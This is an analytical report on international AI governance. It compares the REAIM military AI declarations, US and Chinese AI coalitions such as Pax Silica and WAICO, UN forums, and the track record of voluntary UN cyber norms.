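The 2023 REAIM Call to Action has 25 points. In the first 16, supporters mostly recognise, acknowledge or stress things. The other nine are requests, and a state could meet most of them by funding research, training staff and writing a national strategy.

The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) contains firmer principles, under which humans remain responsible for how armed forces use AI and that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". It also gives special attention to weapons, systems that advise commanders, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. But states committed only to further discussion of testing and oversight.

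Spain, which hosted the 2026 summit, wanted to turn these principles into "effective and tangible measures", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026*. The resulting Pathways to Action includes steps that an auditor could check. Armed forces would keep audit trails, write testing requirements into their procurement rules and train operators before a system enters service. Each government would ideally name an official to coordinate the work, such as a chief responsible AI officer.

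| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Human oversight, bearing in mind people's limits | Appropriate human judgement and control over the use of force | AI advice should support human judgement, not replace it |
| Testing | A warning against adopting AI without enough testing | Further discussion of testing protocols | Testing requirements in doctrine and procurement |
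| Legal review of weapons | Nothing | Encouragement to develop review procedures | Conduct reviews, consistent with existing legal obligations |
| Records | Nothing | Better traceability | Audit trails, incident reports, after-action reviews |
| Contact between states | Exchange of good practice | Unspecified confidence-building measures | Table-top exercises, possible visits and crisis-communication arrangements |
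| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control over actions critical to their use | Nothing |
| Spread of weapons of mass destruction | Nothing | Prevent AI from contributing to it | Nothing |

The 2026 text was more detailed but still undemanding. It invites "all stakeholders, as applicable" to take its measures, several of which begin with "consider" or "encourage". States would explore visits to one another's facilities only "where feasible and consistent with national security". An army that already tests its systems and reviews its weapons would have little to change.

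The Pathways text lacks some of the reassurance that earlier declarations gave defence ministries. The Call to Action warns that adopting AI too slowly "may result in a military disadvantage", and the Blueprint states that work on responsible use does not hamper innovation. The Pathways text has no equivalent of either, so a defence minister worried about falling behind had a longer list of procedures to defend and no such statement to quote to sceptical colleagues.

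### Why the nuclear clause disappeared

States that endorsed the Blueprint agreed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. Because of the word "informing", the clause could cover software that interprets radar warnings as well as the launch order.

The September 2025 report of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Netherlands set up, recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Harjani and Liu found in their RSIS commentary that the Pathways text took up only two of the Commission's five core recommendations, leaving out the nuclear one. At the time of the summit, Denise Garcia, who represented the Commission, was still calling for a ban on AI in nuclear-use decisions, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*.

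Harjani and Liu were not surprised by the omission, because nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on their arsenals. They note that no nuclear-armed state supported the 2025 UN resolution on the subject (80/23). But at least four of those states had accepted the 2024 clause by endorsing the Blueprint: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan (Daum, *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use*, 2024). These states may have objected less to a single clause in a summit text than to a UN resolution devoted to the subject, which its sponsors can bring back in later years with stronger wording.

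Some states without nuclear weapons also opposed the clause. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's report for the UN's disarmament research institute, summarises what states told five regional consultations in 2025. Several Latin American and Caribbean governments, whose region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, feared that the wording could make nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Spain may have hoped that removing the clause would win these governments over, but Chile, Ecuador and Panama are the only Latin American countries on the 2026 list published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

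### The American declaration of 2023

On the last day of the summit in The Hague, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Javadi and Onderco (2024), in *What does global military AI governance need?*, report that this surprised the organisers. By November 2023, 32 states had endorsed the declaration. By January 2024, 51 had, including every EU member.

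*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the declaration, which Steene helped develop as a Pentagon official, and adds a commentary. The declaration's ten measures include legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence systems, operator training, well-defined uses, rigorous testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states also promised to publish appropriate information about how they carry out the measures. According to the commentary, however, states should make the design of their systems transparent to their own defence personnel but need not open it to anyone else.

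The new procedures in the Pathways text probably do not explain why the United States refused to endorse it in 2026. Three years earlier, the United States had itself proposed testing, training, legal reviews and auditable records in a declaration about as specific. The Pathways text adds more contact with other states, such as visits and crisis communication, but none of that is compulsory. The refusal more likely reflects a change in what the administration was willing to endorse than a change in what the Pentagon could accept.

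The American declaration's standing under Donald Trump is unclear. The Blueprint lists it among related initiatives, but the Pathways text omits it while mentioning UN resolutions and the Global Commission's report. The omission suggests that the declaration matters less than it did, but not that Washington has disowned it.

The American declaration may also have affected China's choices. Javadi and Onderco think the Call to Action left it out partly to keep China's endorsement. China signed the Call in The Hague while recommending that states work through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. The 2024 Blueprint named the American declaration, and China attended the ministerial dialogue but declined to endorse the Blueprint. This explanation fits the first two summits but not the third, when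 the text no longer mentioned the American declaration and China still did not join.

### Does rivalry explain who stayed away?

The Netherlands endorsed the declaration, but its defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". They wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves when their adversaries might not, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. He added that fast progress in Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use.

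His description fits binding limits on weapons better than it fits this declaration, which a state could sign and then ignore. The list of endorsers can still provide a test of the broader idea that governments held back from signing because they feared their rivals. If they did, states with a dangerous neighbour that had not signed should have been the most reluctant to sign.

Many states with tense or hostile relations with a neighbor signed. Ukraine signed although it is at war with Russia, and so did Finland, Norway and Georgia, which border Russia. South Korea signed without North Korea, Pakistan without India, and Armenia without Azerbaijan. Japan and the Philippines, which have territorial disputes with China, signed without it.

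The pattern inside the EU gives the rivalry explanation more support. Of the 27 members, 22 are on the list. The other five, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, had all endorsed both the Call to Action and the American declaration. All but Slovakia, along with Finland, had recently decided to leave the humanitarian treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of Russia. According to MAG, a charity that clears landmines, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow on 10 January and 20 February. The A Coruña summit took place between those last two dates.

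| EU members | Endorsed the 2026 text | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the mine-ban treaty (5) | Finland | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| Others (22) | 21 states | Slovakia |

This is a strong association, but it does not show that the four thought the Pathways text would weaken their armies. Unlike the mine ban, the Pathways text forbids nothing. A government that had just defended leaving the mine ban might have preferred not to explain a new agreement on restraint to its voters, even a harmless one. None of the five appears to have given a public reason, and Finland left the mine ban but still endorsed the AI text.

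The five absences also account for only part of the fall. Two EU members that had not endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, Austria and Ireland, endorsed the later declaration, so the number of EU endorsers fell from 25 to 22. The number from outside the EU fell from 32 to 23. Most of the lost support came from countries that do not border Russia or take part in the EU's debates about it.

### Strain with Washington, delay, the UN and fatigue

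Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. In the weeks before the summit, Europeans worried that the United States might annex Greenland, a territory of Denmark. A government that depends on American protection could reasonably avoid a text that the United States refused to sign. The Baltic states and Poland fit this explanation as well as they fit the one about Russia, since the United States had also endorsed the 2023 texts that they endorsed. But Denmark signed, as did Britain, Japan and South Korea, which also rely on their alliances with the United States.

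The summit was also delayed. Spain had first scheduled it for the second half of 2025, and Harjani and Liu think the delay slowed its momentum somewhat. The delay alone probably did not reduce endorsements by much, since attendance was close to Seoul's and Trump would have been in office on either date. It may have mattered mainly because it moved the meeting into the middle of the dispute over Greenland.

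Some observers blame the UN General Assembly for drawing states away from REAIM. The Assembly adopted resolutions on military AI in 2024 (79/239) and 2025 (80/58), and the second called for a three-day exchange of views in Geneva, planned for June 2026. Harjani and Liu call this explanation misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both resolutions to bring ideas from the summits to more countries. The sponsors did not intend to replace the summits, but other governments could still treat the Assembly as a substitute. Afina found that a significant number of states, in several regions, doubted that a forum outside the UN could last as a place for governments to negotiate. Some wanted to give the UN priority because they had little money or staff for both. With the Geneva talks only four months away, a small foreign ministry had a practical reason to save its effort for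 them. The UN explanation does not apply to the United States, whose administration rejects a UN role in governing AI.

Fatigue is harder to test. REAIM had produced three outcome documents in three years, and endorsing each one took work. Officials said that several ministries had to clear an endorsement and that some officials first saw the drafts at the summit. They also said that separate invitations to different ministries set those ministries against each other. States without a national policy on military AI often felt unable to endorse anything until they had one. Slow clearance explains some of the low initial count at the third summit, since 35 states had signed by the close and ten more joined later. It explains less of the fall since 2024, because officials made the same complaints about the first two summits, whose texts won far more support.

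The change in the text is a better-supported explanation. Afina, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a nonbinding document. This may be because governments disagreed during the consultations about what "responsible" AI should mean. Some thought it should mean preventing the technology from making armed forces more lethal, while others thought adopting AI was itself responsible, provided armies obeyed international law. Both groups can endorse a short statement that military AI should be responsible, but they will disagree about the purpose of a procurement rule.

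Across the three summits, the share of attending states that endorsed the declarations fell as the texts became more specific, slightly in 2024 and steeply in 2026. This fits the prediction that vague texts draw more signatures. But the steep drop also followed the change of government in Washington, so the wording may explain only part of it. The main evidence that the wording mattered on its own is what delegates privately told an adviser.

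### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The United States and China stayed out of REAIM's 2026 text, but they had already made a commitment to each other. At a summit in Lima in November 2024, two months after China declined to endorse the Blueprint and its nuclear clause, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS (2025) took their statement as a sign that governments widely shared the concern. The two governments issued no joint document, but each included the point in its own written account of the meeting.

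The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Blueprint's clause also covers all the critical actions that inform and carry out that decision. China could therefore accept the Lima statement and still want to keep AI in its warning systems. Even so, its agreement in Lima makes it unlikely that China refused the Blueprint because it opposed the basic principle of human control.

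Later exchanges have covered a wider range of subjects but produced less written text. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the two sides described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such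 agreement in any written statement from the talks.

| Date | Subject | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Written accounts from both governments |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | American announcement |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | AI "always under human control" | China's account |
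| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans involved in all military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks only |

If Bessent described the promise accurately, it is broader than the one made in Lima because it would cover every drone strike as well as nuclear weapons. Until China confirms it, the Lima statement is the only one of these military AI commitments that both governments have put in writing in matching terms.

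The incident channel is the most practical of the later steps. In February, Washington and Beijing both declined to endorse a text that invites states to consider crisis-communication arrangements, but by September Washington was announcing one with Beijing. Neither government seems to object to the measure itself. They may prefer to adopt it without 45 other governments, some of which would ask for progress reports. A channel between two governments also has the practical advantage that each will soon learn whether the other responds.

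## Why do states without leading AI companies sign, and why do rival groups write their own texts?

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the rest, according to a UN scientific panel whose findings Brookings summarises. Most governments have no frontier developer to restrain, so keeping a promise about frontier AI requires almost nothing of them. That explains why they rarely refuse to sign, but not why they choose to sign, or why dozens of them have joined new American and Chinese groups since December 2025.

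### What governments ask for

The best direct evidence comes from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN agency for digital technologies, reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access to AI) first, while most other groups put safety first.

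The submissions were not a representative survey. Aneja and Gupta (2026) note in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society sent the largest share and that more than half came from Asia and Africa. A government that ranks capacity-building first may also care about safety. But governments, not civil society, decide whether to sign declarations, so the ranking helps explain how the civilian summits could gain signatories while shifting their focus from catastrophic risk at Bletchley to access in New Delhi.

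The UN General Assembly had already agreed easily on capacity-building. In March 2024 it adopted an American-led resolution (78/265) on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, co-sponsored by more than 120 states, including China. That July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution (78/311) on cooperation in capacity-building, co-sponsored by more than 140. Both texts were nonbinding and left out military uses. The American text, quoted in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski 2025), pairs new opportunities for development with a warning about improper or malicious use, so governments that cared about either found their concern in it. The Chinese text made no demands of American companies, and opposing it would have meant opposing help for poorer countries.

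The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. It does this when no member asks for one, so a government can let through a text it dislikes. In August 2025 the Assembly approved the Global Dialogue by consensus after months of talks led by Spain and Costa Rica, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The United States opposes global governance of AI but still sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva.

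### What a signature can bring

Many governments want a say in rules that others have written so far. Natorski finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI. When the Global Dialogue was launched in 2025, Iraq spoke for the G77, a large bloc of developing countries, and asked for action on gaps in infrastructure and skills. China told the UN that AI governance must not become a game for a club of wealthy nations. But joining the Dialogue gives a government little influence, because the Dialogue decides little. Aneja and Gupta point out that it cannot enforce anything, and its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

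Signing may also bring training. Xi Jinping has pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China divided them evenly among the 134 members of the G77, each would get about seven a year. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought China had done more for other countries by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments. Anyone can download those models, whether or not their government has signed a declaration.

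Access to the best American models depends much more on politics. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June 2026 to give other countries access to advanced models from companies such as Anthropic. Washington had recently held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Brookings found that many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, wanted reassurance that they would not lose access. Signing an American text is an easy way to look like a trusted partner, though it doesn't guarantee access.

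Some governments sign because they hope for investment. Kazakhstan wants to stop being only a supplier of raw materials, and its government's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* lists mineral processing, data centres and training for engineers among its aims. The American money on offer is modest so far. In July 2026 the State Department invited bids for three projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. One would start in Panama with a system to speed shipments of chips and minerals through its ports.

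Ties to the host also matter, as the membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) illustrates. China founded WAICO in Shanghai in July 2026, and 37 states had signed its founding agreement by August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The signatories include eight of the 14 countries that border China by land, but only about one in six of the UN's other members. Proximity brings trade, loans, political pressure and friendship, and a membership list doesn't show which of these mattered most.

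### Why countries volunteer to host

Hosting takes far more work than signing, but the host also drafts the text and usually chooses the guests. France gave the Paris summit a theme of AI in the public interest, and India focused its declaration on access. France also has a company to promote, the AI developer Mistral. When France hosted the G7 in June 2026, it brought Mistral executives to lunch with world leaders, alongside executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Brookings describes this as a continuation of French strategy at the Paris summit.

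India used its summit to improve its position with both Washington and developing countries. It joined Pax Silica the same week, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that some observers saw the group as a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. India had good reason to join because it is building its own chip industry.

The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded the REAIM summits, have no leading AI developer and no nuclear weapons. Their influence comes mostly from industry, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and Korean companies make most of the memory chips used with them. Neither country can limit what larger armed forces do, but running a summit lets them propose the terms in which those forces discuss AI. Prestige is probably another motive. CSIS thinks concern for their reputation is one reason Western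 states supported the Global Dialogue, and a host stands to gain more prestige than a participant.

Hosting also gives governments a reason to write weaker texts, because on the closing day journalists can count signatures but not changes in behaviour. By the close, 86 states had signed India's vague text and 35 had signed Spain's more detailed one.

### Pax Silica, the Opportunity Partnership and WAICO

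The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology think tank, lists the seven original signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By the end of its second summit in June 2026, the group had 24 signatories, including the EU.

At the same summit, 35 countries and regions signed a broader text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They support "pro-innovation" regulation and plan to cooperate on energy, minerals, chips and data centres. The copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions neither safety nor risk, and its promises use the verbs "aim", "seek" and "endeavor".

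China responded three weeks later, on 16 July, when representatives of 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures at the end of the month.

| | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity Partnership | WAICO |
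|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | United States | China |
| Signatories | 24 in June 2026, 25 by August | 35 | 29 at founding, 37 by August |
| Legal form | Nonbinding declaration | Nonbinding statement | Treaty creating an organisation |
| What members may gain | Joint investment projects, supply-chain cooperation | A public link to Washington, little else so far | Training, technical cooperation, help matching suppliers with buyers |

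WAICO is the only one of the three with the legal form of a treaty, but it appears to demand little of its members. SESEC describes a council that takes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. WAICO's priorities are capacity-building, practical projects and support for the UN, none of which limits what a member may build. WAICO illustrates Raustiala's point that legal form and depth are separate.

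Experts at the Brookings discussion questioned what Pax Silica could offer without a public plan, and called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African states had joined WAICO, but ten of the 29 founders on SESEC's list are African. Bean defends the American group in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but concedes that critics find it unfocused and inconsistent, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

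Only Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica, which has 24 members, and WAICO, which has 37. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 of the Pax Silica members, and Brookings lists the other three. Older forums overlap much more with WAICO. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, whose members, listed in OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, include the United States and most of the EU. Kenya signed all four civilian summit texts before it helped to found WAICO, and Georgia and Pakistan are both in WAICO and on the 2026 REAIM list.

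### Hedging between Washington and Beijing

Hedging means keeping ties with rival powers so that a quarrel with one, or its failure to deliver, does less damage. Kazakhstan has long hedged between Russia, China and the West, a policy that the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, describes as vital to the country's survival. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June and WAICO on 16 July, according to The Times of Central Asia.

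Southeast Asian governments hedge quietly between the United States and China. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) reports that, of the countries in the region, only Singapore and the Philippines had joined Pax Silica. Malaysia and Indonesia, which have close technology ties to both powers, stayed out of the American group but signed up to WAICO. The United Arab Emirates leans toward the United States. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), an Emirati official visiting Washington for the Pax Silica summit described the country's goal as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners".

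Washington has considered making it harder for states to join competing AI initiatives. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026), a Reuters report from August, describes a draft letter to the 35 signatories of the Opportunity statement. The draft states that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration "a commitment" that a state cannot combine with membership of conflicting initiatives. It does not name China, and Reuters could not determine when Washington meant to send it.

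The letter is meant to make a signature better evidence of a government's loyalties. A government can join Pax Silica today while hoping for Chinese training and loans, so its signature reveals little. If joining meant giving up WAICO, a signature would reveal much more, but fewer governments would sign. The early response suggests that the drop could be large. According to bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026), Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan both reacted badly to the idea. Uzbekistan is a WAICO member that also wants closer cooperation with the United States.

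### Common ground, or a choice of the easiest text?

When states take an issue to whichever body suits them, or start a new one, they do something similar to forum shopping, the legal term for picking the court most likely to rule in a client's favour. The United States led a UN resolution on AI in 2024, rejected UN governance of AI in 2025 and by mid-2026 was gathering signatures for its own texts. China argues that the UN should be the main forum, yet it founded an organisation that China Economic Review describes as outside the UN system.

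Optimists see the number of forums as useful. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that small coalitions can advance shared priorities when the whole UN is stuck, and that the UN can then connect their work. It cites Costa Rica's proposal for a minimum set of compatible rules by 2027, including shared terms, comparable risk categories and common ways to report incidents. Costa Rica belongs to Pax Silica, but a WAICO member could adopt the same rules. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026), a Cambridge study of 327 official policy documents, also rejects the view that AI diplomacy is a zero-sum race between the United States and China.

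On a pessimistic view, a government with several texts to choose from will sign the least demanding one and present it as proof of responsibility. The Opportunity statement lends this some support, since it mentions no dangers but still lets governments show that they are cooperating on AI. However, its signatories have not renounced the other declarations they signed. Japan, for instance, remains on the Bletchley list.

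Each view fits a different kind of promise. Vocabulary agreed in one forum can spread to others, but a promise of restraint applies only to the governments that make it, and reluctant governments can join a rival forum that doesn't require one. Capacity-building has appeared in almost every text, including the American and Chinese ones, but almost none has set limits on dangerous models.

When the United States turned to protecting technology, fewer governments signed. In November 2026, officials from ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The ten included India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but not Kazakhstan or the EU. Koremenos and colleagues expect a smaller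 membership when cheating is a serious worry, though the United States may simply have invited fewer governments.

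## What happened to the voluntary norms for cyber operations?

The first AI declarations date from 2023, so there has been little time to see whether governments keep them. Voluntary norms for cyber operations, which use computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage another state's systems, have a longer record. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 such norms, and every UN member has since accepted them. Hackers working for some of the same governments have continued to break into other countries' power grids, satellite networks and water systems.

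### How 20 governments agreed on 11 norms

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 and wanted a treaty against "information weapons". Tikk and Kerttunen, who both advised members of the UN's expert groups, think in *Parabasis* (2018) that one Russian aim was to offset the American lead in military computing that the Gulf War had revealed. The United States called general principles premature, and Britain replied that the law of armed conflict already covered the new technology. Both suspected Russia of seeking control over information that crossed its borders.

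The UN handed the dispute to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small panel of state representatives that can issue a report only if every member agrees. The first group failed in 2005, and its chair complained that the members "spoke different languages" on essential issues even with translation. According to *The end of the road for the UN GGE process* (Henriksen, 2019), the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and during Russia's war with Georgia in 2008 made governments more worried. A second group agreed on a short report in 2010. In 2013 a third group accepted that international law applies to what states do online, and Russia temporarily stopped insisting on a treaty.

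The fourth group finished its work in June 2015. Its report, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015), contains 11 recommendations, nearly all of which leave governments some discretion.

| States should | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|
| Cooperate on measures to make cyberspace more stable | No specific measures |
| Consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker | "Consider" |
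| Not let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts | Only if they "knowingly" allow it |
| Consider how best to cooperate against terrorist and criminal use | "Consider" |
| Respect UN resolutions on human rights and privacy online | The resolutions are not binding |
| Not damage or impair critical infrastructure | Only acts that already violate international law |
| Protect their own critical infrastructure | "Appropriate measures" |
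| Respond to requests for help from a state under attack | "Appropriate requests" |
| Protect supply chains and try to stop the spread of malicious tools | "Reasonable steps", "seek to prevent" |
| Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly | "Encourage" |
| Not harm another state's emergency response teams, or use their own for attacks | Little, except that the teams must be "authorized" |

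The norm against attacking infrastructure attracted the most attention, but it covers only activity by a state "contrary to its obligations under international law", so on paper it adds nothing to a state's existing duties. The report does not define critical infrastructure and only suggests that governments might share their own lists. It also says that developing countries may not be able to carry out the norms until they have more capacity, and it does not set up a body to monitor compliance.

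### Why Washington, Moscow and Beijing all accepted the text

Each government could see the text as serving its own plans. PIR Center's *UN GGE makes another step forward agreeing on the rules* (2015), a commentary from a Russian think tank, noted that early press accounts in both the United States and Russia called the report a national success. Russia's negotiator openly hoped that the norms would become a binding convention. The United States had long opposed such a treaty because, according to Nye's *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* (2022), it considered a broad one unverifiable and saw it as an attempt to limit American capabilities.

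The layout of the 2015 report helped to sustain both hopes. The 2013 report had discussed norms and international law under one heading, but the 2015 report put them in separate sections. Tikk and Kerttunen explain that, as a result, nobody could present states' disagreement over how the law applied as proof that the world needed a new treaty.

The experts also worded the most sensitive points so that nobody had to concede anything. They noted an "inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law", which an American lawyer could read as the right of self-defence and a Russian one as something less. They listed principles from the law of war, such as proportionality, without stating that this law governs cyber operations. An American proposal for a norm against stealing trade secrets for commercial gain was left out, and PIR Center thought that China had probably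 blocked it.

Henriksen suspects China of "fence sitting", since a government that is waiting to see how the technology develops has reason to prefer unclear rules. If so, the 2015 text would have appealed to Beijing because it settled little.

In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report. The UN's *OEWG zero draft* (2021) records that states agreed to this by consensus, so norms written by 20 governments gained the formal support of all 193 UN members.

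### The failure of 2017 and the two rival groups

The next GGE had to answer how international law applies, a question its predecessor had avoided. The group broke up in June 2017 without a report. According to The Cipher Brief, its members disagreed about how the law applies in general, the right of self-defence, and countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps a state may take to make an offender stop.

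Cuba objected publicly that the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. Russia and China also opposed it, according to *Back to Square One*, an analysis by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. The Russian envoy, Andrei Krutskikh, argued that states should not gain rights to retaliate before attackers could be reliably identified. The American expert, Markoff (2017), concluded in *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* that those who refused to affirm the law believed their states were free to act in cyberspace without limits.

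The talks failed when the experts tried to replace vague wording with precise wording, not because they were divided over the 11 norms already agreed. Markoff reported progress on how to implement those norms, and nobody renounced them afterwards, but they stayed as vague as before.

In 2018 Russia and the United States took competing proposals to the UN. Russia wanted an open-ended working group that any member state could join. The digital rights network APC pointed out that this group would have the power to change the agreed norms as well as add to them. The United States wanted another small expert group. According to a UN press release, the First Committee approved both, the Russian draft by 109 votes to 45 and the American one by 139 to 11.

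The UN has 193 members, so at least 55 must have voted for both the American and Russian texts. Many governments evidently saw no need to choose between Washington and Moscow, just as some have since kept ties with both American and Chinese AI initiatives. The full Assembly then adopted the Russian text by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions, according to UNODA's *First Committee Resolutions and Decisions Database*.

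The two groups ended up with one set of norms rather than two. The open group adopted a report by consensus in March 2021, which World Politics Review's *A Breakthrough for Global Cyber Governance* called extraordinary, though the report itself made only limited progress. The smaller expert group reached consensus two months later and added guidance on how to carry out each of the 11 norms.

### From temporary groups to a permanent mechanism

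A second open-ended group, chaired by Singapore's ambassador Burhan Gafoor, held 11 sessions between 2021 and July 2025 and kept meeting after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the group with a global directory of officials whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. The group's final report, adopted by consensus on 11 July 2025, replaced the temporary groups with a permanent body called the Global Mechanism.

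To reach that consensus, negotiators cut a draft checklist for putting the norms into practice from the final report. It was the most practical proposal about the norms, and Digital Watch reports that many delegations were disappointed. The checklist would have been voluntary, but it would have made it easier to see which governments had done nothing.

The Global Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that delegates to the July meeting adopted an agenda without objection and discussed ransomware, attacks on infrastructure and the way AI helps less skilled attackers. Nicaragua and Venezuela complained that the chair had picked the leaders of two working groups without a decision by all members. Other states protested that objections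 had kept some outside organisations from taking part. The meeting was largely about procedure, so it is too early to judge whether a permanent body will do more than its predecessors.

### The Paris Call and the late American signature

On 12 November 2018, while the UN was divided over cyber norms, French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a nonbinding declaration of nine principles that companies and civil society groups could join as well as states. More than 50 governments supported it at the start, along with Microsoft, Google and hundreds of other organisations. The United States, China and Russia stayed out.

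The Trump administration gave no detailed public explanation for its refusal, which seems odd given the contents of the Call. One principle opposes the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, a norm the US had failed to get into the 2015 UN report. Another opposes attacks on critical infrastructure. Politics is a likelier explanation than any worry the US military, with its strong cyber forces, might have had about the principle protecting the "public core" of the internet. The administration distrusted multilateral projects, and the day before the launch Macron had criticised nationalism in a speech that Trump attended.

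Vice President Kamala Harris announced American support for the Paris Call during a visit to Paris in November 2021. The text had not changed since 2018, so its wording cannot explain the change in the American position. The United States had a new government, which also needed to repair relations with France after Australia dropped a French submarine contract two months earlier in favour of a deal with the United States and Britain. The reason for the American return to the AI summits in New Delhi is harder to isolate, because the wording changed and relations with the host improved at the same time.

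The United States' decision to join changed very little in practice. It had already accepted most of the principles elsewhere, the Call has no system for checking compliance, and neither China nor Russia followed. France gained a more impressive list of supporters, which by then included about 80 states.

### Did China stop stealing trade secrets?

The best evidence that a voluntary cyber promise affected conduct comes from an agreement between the United States and China. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither country would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. China had probably kept the same idea out of the UN report only three months earlier. Before Xi's state visit that September, the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and officials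 were threatening sanctions.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published a study of 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for its government. Reuters reported that, by FireEye's figures, breaches by such groups had fallen by about 90% in two years, which dates the start of the decline to 2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributed the decline to causes including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure.

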